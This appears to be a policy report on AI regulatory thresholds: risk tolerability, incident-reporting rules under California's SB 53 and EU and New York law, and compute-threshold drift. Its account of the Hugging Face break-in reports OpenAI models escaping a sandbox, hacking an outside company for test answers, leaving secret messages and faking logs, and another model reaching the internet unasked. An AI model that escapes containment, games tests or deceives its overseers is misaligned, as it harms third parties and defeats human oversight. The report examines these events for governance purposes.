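Swiss limits for industrial installations and tunnels start much lower, with 1,000 deaths unacceptable above 1 in a billion a year. The Swiss curve is also steeper, with *a* at 2, so reducing the deaths by a factor of 20, to 50, raises the permitted frequency by a factor of 20 × 20 = 400, to 1 in 2.5 million a year. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year. The California committee's analyses do not connect the state's figure of 50 with the British one.

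Three respectable methods thus give 1 in 500, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2.5 million. The results probably differ partly because one limit covers a transport route, another a factory and the third a tunnel. The effect of an AI limit would also depend on what it covers. If the limit of 1 in 5,000 applied to each model and 30 frontier models were in use, the combined risk could reach 30 in 5,000, or 0.6 per cent a year. If it applied to the whole industry, each model's share would be 1 in 150,000. A legislature would have to choose between these, and the curve provides no basis for the choice. The curve also counts only deaths, so applying it to SB 53's threshold, which includes serious injuries, would require a further adjustment.

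### When there is no accident record

Suppose a legislature capped the risk of disaster at 1 in 5,000 a year for each model. Developers could not show they were meeting that limit just by pointing to a record without disasters. After *n* years of operation without a disaster, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that it is below 1 in 5,000 would take about 15,000 years of disaster-free operation, or 500 years with 30 models running at once. The models would also have to stay the same throughout, but developers replace theirs every few months.

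Nuclear engineers also had few meltdowns to study, so they broke an accident into smaller failures for which they had records, such as a stuck valve or a pump that doesn't start, and combined the probabilities. A developer can try this with the five steps towards a biological attack, but few of those steps have comparable records, and errors in the estimates multiply. If the estimate for each step is too low by a factor of three, the final estimate is too low by a factor of 3^5, or 243, which is more than the hundredfold distance between "unacceptable" and "acceptable" on the British scale. If the errors are independent and partly cancel out, the typical error is still about twelvefold.

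Attackers also make risk harder to estimate because, unlike mechanical parts such as valves, they can adapt to safeguards. A terrorist who fails at one step may try another route or switch to a different model, so past success rates are a poor guide to future ones.

Working backwards from the limit to a capability threshold has the same problem. Suppose ten novices a year try to use a model for an attack that would kill at least 50 people. To stay within 1 in 5,000, the model may raise each novice's chance of success by no more than 1 in 50,000. If safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts, the permitted increase for an attempt that gets through is 1 in 500. Even then, confirming that the model was below the threshold would require a laboratory study of about 1,500 novices with no successes, assuming they would have had almost no chance without the model. The company would also have to defend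 its guesses about the number of attackers and the strength of its safeguards.

The calculation is still useful because it shows which assumptions affect the result most. In this example, safeguards that stop 90 per cent of attempts instead of 99 would cut the permitted increase tenfold, so a careful company would test its safeguards at least as hard as the model's knowledge of biology. A rough estimate can also settle extreme cases. If a developer puts the yearly risk at 1 in 50, a twelvefold overestimate would still leave it at 1 in 600, well above the limit. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 would be inconclusive, since a twelvefold underestimate would put the true risk at about 1 in 830. Governments can therefore use tolerability curves to work out what level of danger it would be consistent to accept, but they can't yet use them to certify that a particular model is below that level. This supports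 Koessler and colleagues' advice to use such limits to inform decisions rather than determine them.

### What Europe asks companies to accept

The EU lets developers set the acceptable level of risk but requires them to explain their choice. Under the AI Act, measures against systemic risk should take account of severity and probability. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, sets out a procedure for doing this. For each of the main systemic risks, a company that signs the code must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may add estimates of risk. It must explain why staying within its chosen tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. It may go ahead with developing or releasing the model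 only if it judges the risks acceptable.

The Code contains no maximum probability and no minimum number of deaths. Two companies could accept very different risks and both follow it, as long as each could defend its reasoning to the AI Office. Like Koessler and colleagues' proposal, the Code relies on capabilities, but it lacks the publicly chosen level of risk from which they would derive the thresholds. European officials would have struggled to agree on such a level, because the British and Swiss limits are so far apart. Without it, the companies whose products create the risk are also the first to decide how much of it the public should bear.

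## Reporting thresholds: what must be reported, and how fast

A duty to report incidents has two thresholds. A severity condition determines which events a developer must report, and a deadline determines how soon. Deadlines, such as 72 hours or 15 days, are easier to compare, but they apply only to events that meet the severity condition. One event fell short of that condition in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers and California officials concluded that state law did not require OpenAI to report it.

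### The deadlines

Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that law enforcement can respond in ways the emergency office may not be able to, and that the developer must still report to the office within the 15 days.

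The 24-hour rule gives less early warning than it seems to. It applies only to critical safety incidents, and most kinds of incident on the law's list require that someone has already been harmed. A developer that discovers a model is about to hurt someone for the first time may therefore have no duty under this rule to warn anyone.

New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, with the same 24-hour exception. Developers need to do little more to meet the shorter deadline. A report to California's emergency office must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend it later. The best argument for the longer period is that a company may need time to decide whether an event qualifies, but clearer severity conditions would make that decision faster.

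Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice have different deadlines for different harms, counted from the day they learn that their model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the trained values of its parameters);
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

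These deadlines make more sense as a ranking by urgency than by severity, since a company has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack. An attack may still be spreading when the company learns of it, and other potential victims can protect themselves if they hear in time. The first report can be brief, because the company must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

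### The severity conditions

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Weights:** someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm, which brings in the law's figures of more than 50 victims or $1 billion of damage.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
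- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The events on the list differ widely in severity. A loss of control that causes one broken arm must be reported, although that injury is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. Only the deception category covers an event that has harmed nobody.

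Earlier versions of the bill covered more incidents. In its September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes legislators made in response to the bill's opponents, including one that limited certain categories of incident to events that actually cause harm. The committee does not name these categories or give a separate reason for the change. This change most likely added the injury conditions for stolen weights and loss of control.

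Those conditions fit the law's purpose badly. SB 53's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, describe timely reporting as essential for informing public authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", but the law requires a report only once somebody is injured or dead. An emerging risk has usually not hurt anyone yet. If a criminal group stole a frontier model's weights, the developer could never get them back, and officials would benefit most from hearing about the theft before the group used the weights.

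The New York and Illinois definitions follow California's, but New York's original RAISE Act was broader and did not require an injury. It covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, theft of model weights, and critical failures of a developer's controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. California's vetoed SB 1047 used similar wording and a 72-hour deadline.

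The EU's Code also requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if it injures no one. A company must report if it has reason to suspect that its model caused the harm, and cannot wait for proof. The Code's weakness is that it leaves the company to judge how bad a breach must be to count as "serious".

### The Hugging Face break-in

*How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, gives the fullest early account of the incident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks. It kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route out was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached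 one with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without OpenAI's help, and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own testing until days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

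Later findings made the incident look worse. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the evaluation group METR had found that OpenAI's agents (copies of its models working with little supervision) left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

#### The compute threshold

SB 53 requires developers to report an incident only if it involves a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI said the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Transparency reports need not include training compute, so outsiders cannot use them to confirm that either model is above the threshold. If both models were below it, OpenAI would not have had to report the incident under SB 53, whatever the models did, but nobody involved has publicly given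 this as the reason.

#### Models before release

The law's text covers unreleased models because it defines a frontier model by the compute used in training, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. The incident report must also state whether the event was associated with internal use. The law is less clear about a model partway through training. The definition refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could argue that a model does not qualify until its running total passes that figure.

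#### The injury requirement

OpenAI's models escaped the environment meant to contain them and attacked a company that had not agreed to take part. This was a loss of control in any ordinary sense, but no account of the incident reports a death or injury, so it does not fit the category that requires one. There is also no report that anyone stole OpenAI's weights.

The break-in does not qualify as a catastrophe because nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion. It was otherwise the kind of event the category covers, an unsupervised cyberattack by models that had escaped control.

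#### Deception and the exception for evaluations

KQED says the exclusion applies because the law covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Both claims are too broad. The law's deception category requires no injury, and the exception for evaluations applies only to that category.

The exception is also narrow. It applies to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. A test can produce behaviour it was not designed to elicit. In April, a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a closed-off system and make contact once it was out. The model did so, then built a way to reach the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for. A sensible exception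 would cover the requested escape but not the additional steps.

If OpenAI's agents faked their logs to mislead the company's monitoring, their conduct probably met every condition of the deception category except, perhaps, the requirement that the deception show materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could say that cheating on a test is very different from killing 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. A critic could answer that models able to coordinate in secret, falsify their records and break into another company have shown several of the abilities needed for a catastrophic cyberattack. The law does not settle this disagreement because it does not define "materially". If the law did not require an injury for loss of control to be reportable, officials could have avoided this argument and required a report on the facts that OpenAI had already admitted.

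### How officials and OpenAI explained the gap

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local does not quote him naming a clause. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company. This suggests that the office thought the hack was not severe enough, but it does not explain why the deception category didn't apply.

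Snow spoke before METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their findings in late August, so his statement is weak evidence about how the law treats faked logs. The investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI investigated the incident or whether it responded properly, and they could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July.

That limit also matters for the deadline, because OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If the law had covered that activity, a 15-day period starting as late as 31 May would have ended on 15 June, and New York's 72 hours would have ended on 3 June. Either report would have reached officials about a month before Hugging Face announced the breach. Officials could then have asked questions while the problem was still confined to OpenAI, though the report might not have prevented the attack.

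At the same hearing, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met SB 53's thresholds when the legislature passed it. Mission Local thinks she meant how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, but she could also have meant the compute threshold. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

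Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong, though unfinished. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it gave the state several ways to act. He is probably right about the reporting duty, because the models acted on their own and OpenAI's controls failed, and SB 1047 listed both as reportable events. The state would still have had to show that the incident increased the risk of critical harm, but it would not have had to show an injury or argue about deception.

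In November the state published a wider report on AI safety. The California governor's official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends expanding incident reporting and refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. It does not identify the clause that left the Hugging Face break-in outside SB 53, so the state has now confirmed the gap twice without publicly giving a full legal reason for it.

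#### OpenAI's requested amendment

OpenAI had opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). It wants the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defines such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger protections against models that get around a developer's own security during development.

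The emphasis on training and evaluation suggests that OpenAI sees a gap in the law at the development stage. Extending the law to that stage would remove doubt about whether it covers partly trained models, but SB 53 already covers internal use of finished ones. OpenAI's new definition of an incident would change more, because it would require a possible security breach rather than that somebody be hurt.

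The proposed definition is still narrow, and it closely matches the Hugging Face attack that had just embarrassed OpenAI. The day before admitting its part in that attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That escape would probably not count, because it did not obviously threaten any outsider's confidential information. Reuters later linked OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May, and whether that counted could depend on what data the site held. The definition would also miss a model that deceived its developer without attacking anyone else.

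| Wording | Can an event without injury count? | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if a model deceives its developer | Not reportable, according to the state; arguable because of the faked logs |
| SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act | Yes, if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Probably reportable |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably reportable within 5 days, at least for a model on the EU market |
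| OpenAI's proposal | Yes, if it could breach an outsider's security and confidential data | Covered |

### Near-misses and the cost of hearing about them

A high severity threshold excludes near-misses, which are often the least harmful way to learn of a danger. A low one could bring in so many trivial reports that agency staff overlook the important ones. Aviation and data protection have decades of experience with both problems.

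In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to pass the warning to other airlines. A rule that required reports only of injuries would not have covered the United incident, because that flight landed safely.

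The US government responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others voluntarily send it roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives fines and licence suspensions for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days. Analysts screen every report but study only some in full, and they send urgent warnings to the organisations that can act on them. Accidents must be reported to a separate authority. The system shows that an agency can use a large volume of near-miss reports if it sorts them first. Because people choose what to report, the agency can't use the reports to measure how common a hazard is.

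Pilots have a reason to over-report, since a report can protect them from punishment. An AI company may have the opposite incentive, because a report could attract an investigation. Data-breach rules are therefore a closer comparison. Since May 2018, European law has required organisations to notify a regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. They must also warn the people affected, but only if the risk is high.

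Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, received about 14,000 breach reports in the first year, up from about 3,300 the year before. It closed about 12,000 of them, and only about 2,100 of those (17.5 per cent) required action from the organisation. Fewer than 60 led to an improvement plan or a fine. In the early months the office also took about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and roughly a third of callers decided after talking to staff that they had nothing to report.

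These figures support both sides of the argument. About five reports in six needed no further action, so the low threshold produced many reports of little value. But the regulator closed most of its cases within the year, and the 2,100 reports that needed action equalled more than half the total it had received the year before. The new rule may have uncovered problems that organisations would otherwise have kept to themselves, but an increase in breaches could also explain the figures.

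Overload is a weaker objection in frontier AI, because so few companies are above the compute threshold. If 20 developers each reported five near-misses a month, California would receive 1,200 reports a year, a tenth of the number that the British office closed. The governor's office puts the number of recent escapes in the dozens. The total could still grow quickly if developers reported every attempt by an agent to leave its sandbox, or treated each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack as a separate incident. A workable rule would have to define what counts as one event and exclude behaviour that testers asked for and contained.

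California could also give near-misses a slower deadline than emergencies. Large developers already send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They could list contained escapes in those summaries and report within 72 hours any escape that reached the internet. The office can already set some priorities, since it must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out SB 53 with Scott Singer as lead writer, includes the method of sorting incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years (Ziosi 2026).

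More reports would still not solve the problem United's pilots had in 1974. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. The emergency office may share them with other parts of government, and from January 2027 it must publish an annual summary without company names. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and may make companies more candid, but another developer could wait months to learn of a flaw in a type of sandbox it also uses. NASA's practice of removing names and sending urgent warnings would suit such cases better than a yearly summary.

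### What California has proposed

The November recommendations would expand incident reporting and require developers to have independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. The Governor of California's summary gives no new severity condition or deadline for reports. Those details matter more than the general aim, because a broader list of incidents would still exclude most near-misses if it kept the injury requirement.

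Legislators have started turning the recommendations into bills. AB 1, which Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would revise SB 53, including its rules on critical safety incidents, and lower the compute threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 operations (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). If the reporting duty continues to apply to frontier models, developers of models between those two thresholds would have to report incidents for the first time.

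AB 1 would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk. This could widen the deception category, which depends on whether a model's behaviour shows an increase in catastrophic risk. If the bill keeps that connection, a developer might have to report a model that secretly interfered with the training of its successor, even if nobody could show how the incident might lead to 50 deaths. The bill would also place independent evaluators inside companies, where they might notice an incident that a developer had decided it did not need to report.

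## Why a fixed compute number drifts

A fixed compute threshold can become more over-inclusive and more under-inclusive at the same time. Developers train larger models every year, so more models pass the threshold, including many that are no longer among the most advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising Europe's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, which would respond to this trend. Better methods also let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so models as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind can fall below the threshold. AB 1 responds to this second trend by proposing to lower California's threshold.

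### Larger training runs

*Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the chip performance a dollar buys has risen roughly 1.5-fold a year, and the two multiply to a little over five.

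The trend held well until early 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4, with its estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, in March 2023. Fivefold yearly growth from there gives 4.6 × 10^26 by February 2025, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, the model that Elon Musk's company xAI released that month. The exact match is partly luck, since the GPT-4 figure is rough. Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's database to pass the American threshold. If the trend had continued, the largest training run of December 2026 would take about 9 × 10^27 operations, 90 times the American threshold and 900 times the European one.

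Two forecasts estimate how many models will pass each threshold as a result of this growth. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning started with models released between 2017 and 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. They built scenarios for how future releases would be spread across different amounts of training compute, then counted the models above each threshold. They are 90 per cent confident that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. They also expect more models to pass each threshold every year than the year before.

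Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the largest training run of each year from spending on chips, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models' training compute will be spread out below the largest run in much the same pattern as since 2010, adjusted for how many developers stay close to the frontier. It counts models built on the same training run once, so DeepSeek's R1 and the V3 model it was built on are a single entry. A regulator who counted every version separately would get a higher number.

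| Forecast (median) | Around the end of 2026 | End of 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, above 10^25 | 77 | 165 (103 to 306) | Not forecast |
| Kumar and Manning, above 10^26 | 24 | 81 (45 to 148) | Not forecast |
| Epoch AI, above 10^26 | About 30 (10 to 80) | Not given | 235 (61 to 528) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 per cent intervals, while Epoch AI's run from its conservative scenario to its aggressive one. The conservative scenario assumes that spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion and that only three models a year come near the largest run. Even so, 61 models pass 10^26 by 2030. The two forecasts agree fairly well for 2026, but they draw on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Epoch AI left improvements in method out of its calculation because it found little evidence of how they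 affect spending.

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. The number stays steady because the threshold rises with the largest training run.

### Less compute for the same ability

The second trend follows a simple formula:

compute needed after *t* years = original compute ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)^*t*

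Suppose methods improve threefold a year, so that developers need a third as much compute each year to reach the same ability. An ability that once took 10^26 operations then takes:

- 3.3 × 10^25 after one year;
- 1.1 × 10^25 after two years;
- 3.7 × 10^24 after three years.

Biden signed his order in October 2023, slightly more than three years ago. At this rate, a model that would have needed exactly the American threshold of training compute then could now be trained with less than the European threshold.

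If training efficiency triples each year, a model trained with 10^25 operations in late 2026 would match the capability of one trained three years earlier with 2.7 × 10^26, about 13 times GPT-4's total. The European threshold would therefore exempt some models more capable than any that existed when negotiators chose it.

A threshold that moves with the largest training run doesn't solve this problem. If the threshold rises fivefold a year while the compute needed for some dangerous ability falls to a third, the ratio between them grows 15-fold every year. Such a threshold suits a law about the most advanced models of the day, but it works badly for a law meant to cover a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, because that ability stays just as dangerous after the frontier has moved on.

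*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, governments must lower the threshold. If the trend continues, the training would eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, regulating AI by compute would probably be infeasible.

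### How fast methods improve

Researchers have only rough estimates of the speed of this second trend. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* restated the figure in October 2026 with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of two- to sixfold.

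Ho has since raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, he puts the gain at around tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, and admits that he might guess differently on another day. This is the most recent original estimate here, since the later papers mostly repeat older ones. The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, looked at how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach each level of benchmark performance fell. Its 60-fold figure depends on subjective weights for the levels, and the median level gives 16-fold.

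| Yearly gain | Source | What took 10^26, three years later | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 2.7 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 2.3 years |
| 3 | The example above | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 16 | MIRI, median level | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

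The bottom row's rate of 60-fold a year is hard to believe over three years. At that rate, a developer in March 2026 could have matched the original GPT-4 with about 10^20 operations, which a single H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed completes in 34 hours. Gains that large may be real for a few months at some level of performance, but they can't have compounded for long.

Ho doubts that better algorithms alone can sustain even a tenfold yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability. At that rate, the compute needed should have fallen about a million-fold in the almost six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' designs aren't very different. He suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data, including text that other models generate, and that some comes from scale.

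*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports the point about scale by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage was about sixfold in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold, but that is five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If the pattern holds, better methods bring smaller gains on smaller runs. The formula applies the same gain at every size, so it would exaggerate how far the compute needed for a given ability can fall.

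The data behind all these estimates are thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found models that matched earlier ones with 2 to 400 times less compute per year of progress. The median was about tenfold, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three figures of around three- or fourfold, but one comes from the falling prices of open models and another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Many estimates also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Ho made this assumption himself and concedes that it could have badly distorted his results.

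Developers' methods differ a great deal. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found differences of up to 61-fold in the compute that developers need for the same capability. At that extreme, one company could use 1.6 × 10^24 operations to reach a capability that another needs 10^26 to reach. A fixed threshold could then cover the less efficient company's model but miss the other company's equally capable one.

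The same study found that compute still mattered far more than methods at the frontier. Over the period it covered, the leading models' compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in method raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. On this evidence, a fixed threshold should keep catching the most capable models and mainly miss those that match last year's abilities with less compute. Anthropic's figures for 2026 don't fit that prediction well.

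### What developers released

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 that its researchers think reached that threshold and mentions another 22 that might have. For Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 77 to be right, developers would have to release 44 more in the following 18 months, double the pace of the 27 months from GPT-4 onwards, when they released 33. If most of the 22 uncertain models were above the threshold, however, the forecast could easily be too low. Many of the estimates are also rough, because Epoch AI had to infer compute from test scores when developers gave too little information. When it tried this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

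The forecasts for 10^26 look less secure. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above that threshold, and Epoch AI labels its figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Opus 4 "speculative". Several other leading models have no estimate. Reaching 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027 would take 28 more in 18 months, and at least one company that could afford training runs of that size was mostly not doing them.

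On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted on X that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train the company's Claude models. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and some took much less. The models below 10^26 included some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

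According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that cites a follow-up from McCandlish, the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training. California also counts those stages, so the totals can be compared with its threshold.

McCandlish gave no total for any model and didn't say which ones were below the threshold. Since the claim covers only "most" models, the most powerful ones could be above it. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum post, thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably are, and guesses that several of the Opus models are below. He had previously put the Opus 4 family at about 3 × 10^26, an estimate that was too high by a factor of at least three for any of its models below 10^26. The disclosure doesn't cover Claude Opus 4, which came out in 2025, but it gives some reason to suspect that Epoch AI's estimate for that model is also too high.

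The same day, Anthropic also published its record of pre-training loss (errors in predicting text) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss falls whether a developer uses more compute or better methods, so a threshold stated in loss would not go out of date as pre-training became more efficient. But Kaplan points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches a model many of its practical skills. Outsiders could calculate Anthropic's yearly gain in pre-training efficiency directly if they had both the loss and the compute of each model, but the company has released only the loss.

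McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. If he is right, the OpenAI models involved were below the threshold. But IT之家 also reports him saying that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data, so he must be relying on someone else's account of OpenAI's models. His statement is therefore much stronger evidence about Claude than about OpenAI's models.

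OpenAI also appears to have used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. An analysis from September 2025, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, attributes this to the company's focus on post-training a smaller model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-5 was nevertheless the better model. Epoch AI's list gives a rough estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5. If that is correct, GPT-5 was also below the American threshold. The analysis predicted that OpenAI would probably return to larger runs with GPT-6, so this may have been only a pause in the growth of compute.

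### The larger error at each threshold

The evidence suggests that the 10^26 threshold covers too few models rather than too many. It probably still covers few models that it doesn't need to. Grok-3, now almost two years old, may be one, and the forecasts imply that there will be many more by 2028. But Anthropic has said that most of its new models, including some at the frontier, were below the threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would therefore be exempt from SB 53's transparency and incident reports. The evidence is mainly Anthropic's statement, which gives no exact figures, but the company is describing its own models and asking for a threshold that would cover more of them.

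Over-inclusion is larger at 10^25, at least judged by the EU's own aim of covering the most advanced models. Epoch AI's list includes Inflection-2, Mistral Large, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, all with estimates between 1.0 and 1.1 × 10^25. None of them is close to the frontier in late 2026. Kumar and Manning give a median of 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026, but only about 15 a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. The Center for Data Innovation makes the same complaint about the American threshold, saying lawmakers meant it for a handful of systems and it will soon cover a couple of hundred, but for now the criticism fits the European threshold better.

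Some capable models fall below the European threshold. Ho notes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. None of DeepSeek's models is among the 33 on Epoch AI's list. But there is little sign yet that the most capable models are below 10^25, and the Commission can designate one that is.

Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train. If so, other developers could match it with 10^25 operations, the current European threshold, in about three years if training efficiency improves threefold a year, or a year and a half if it improves tenfold. Raising the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would shorten the time until a model at the threshold could match Fable 5.0 to about one year at the slower rate or six months at the faster. It would also immediately remove the presumption of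 systemic risk from most of the Claude models released in 2026.

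## How companies contest the numbers

A common objection to compute thresholds is that they burden small firms, which may have to pay for lawyers and safety tests before they earn much money. Lawmakers usually respond by adding a second threshold, called a floor, based on the model's cost or the company's size. A developer below the floor is exempt from some or all of the duties, however much compute it uses.

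### Floors on cost, revenue and spending

California's SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act set a threshold for training cost, while SB 53 sets one for company revenue. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) proposes a federal law under which a company could meet the financial threshold through either its AI revenue or its spending on AI research.

| Rule | Compute | Floor | Duties that apply only above the floor |
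|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | More than 10^26 | Training compute worth more than $100 million | All |
| SB 53 after committee amendments, July 2025 | More than 10^26 | Company revenue above $100 million | All |
| SB 53 as enacted | More than 10^26 | Revenue of the company and its affiliates above $500 million | The fuller ones |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | More than 10^26 | Training compute worth more than $100 million | All, with separate coverage of distilled models |
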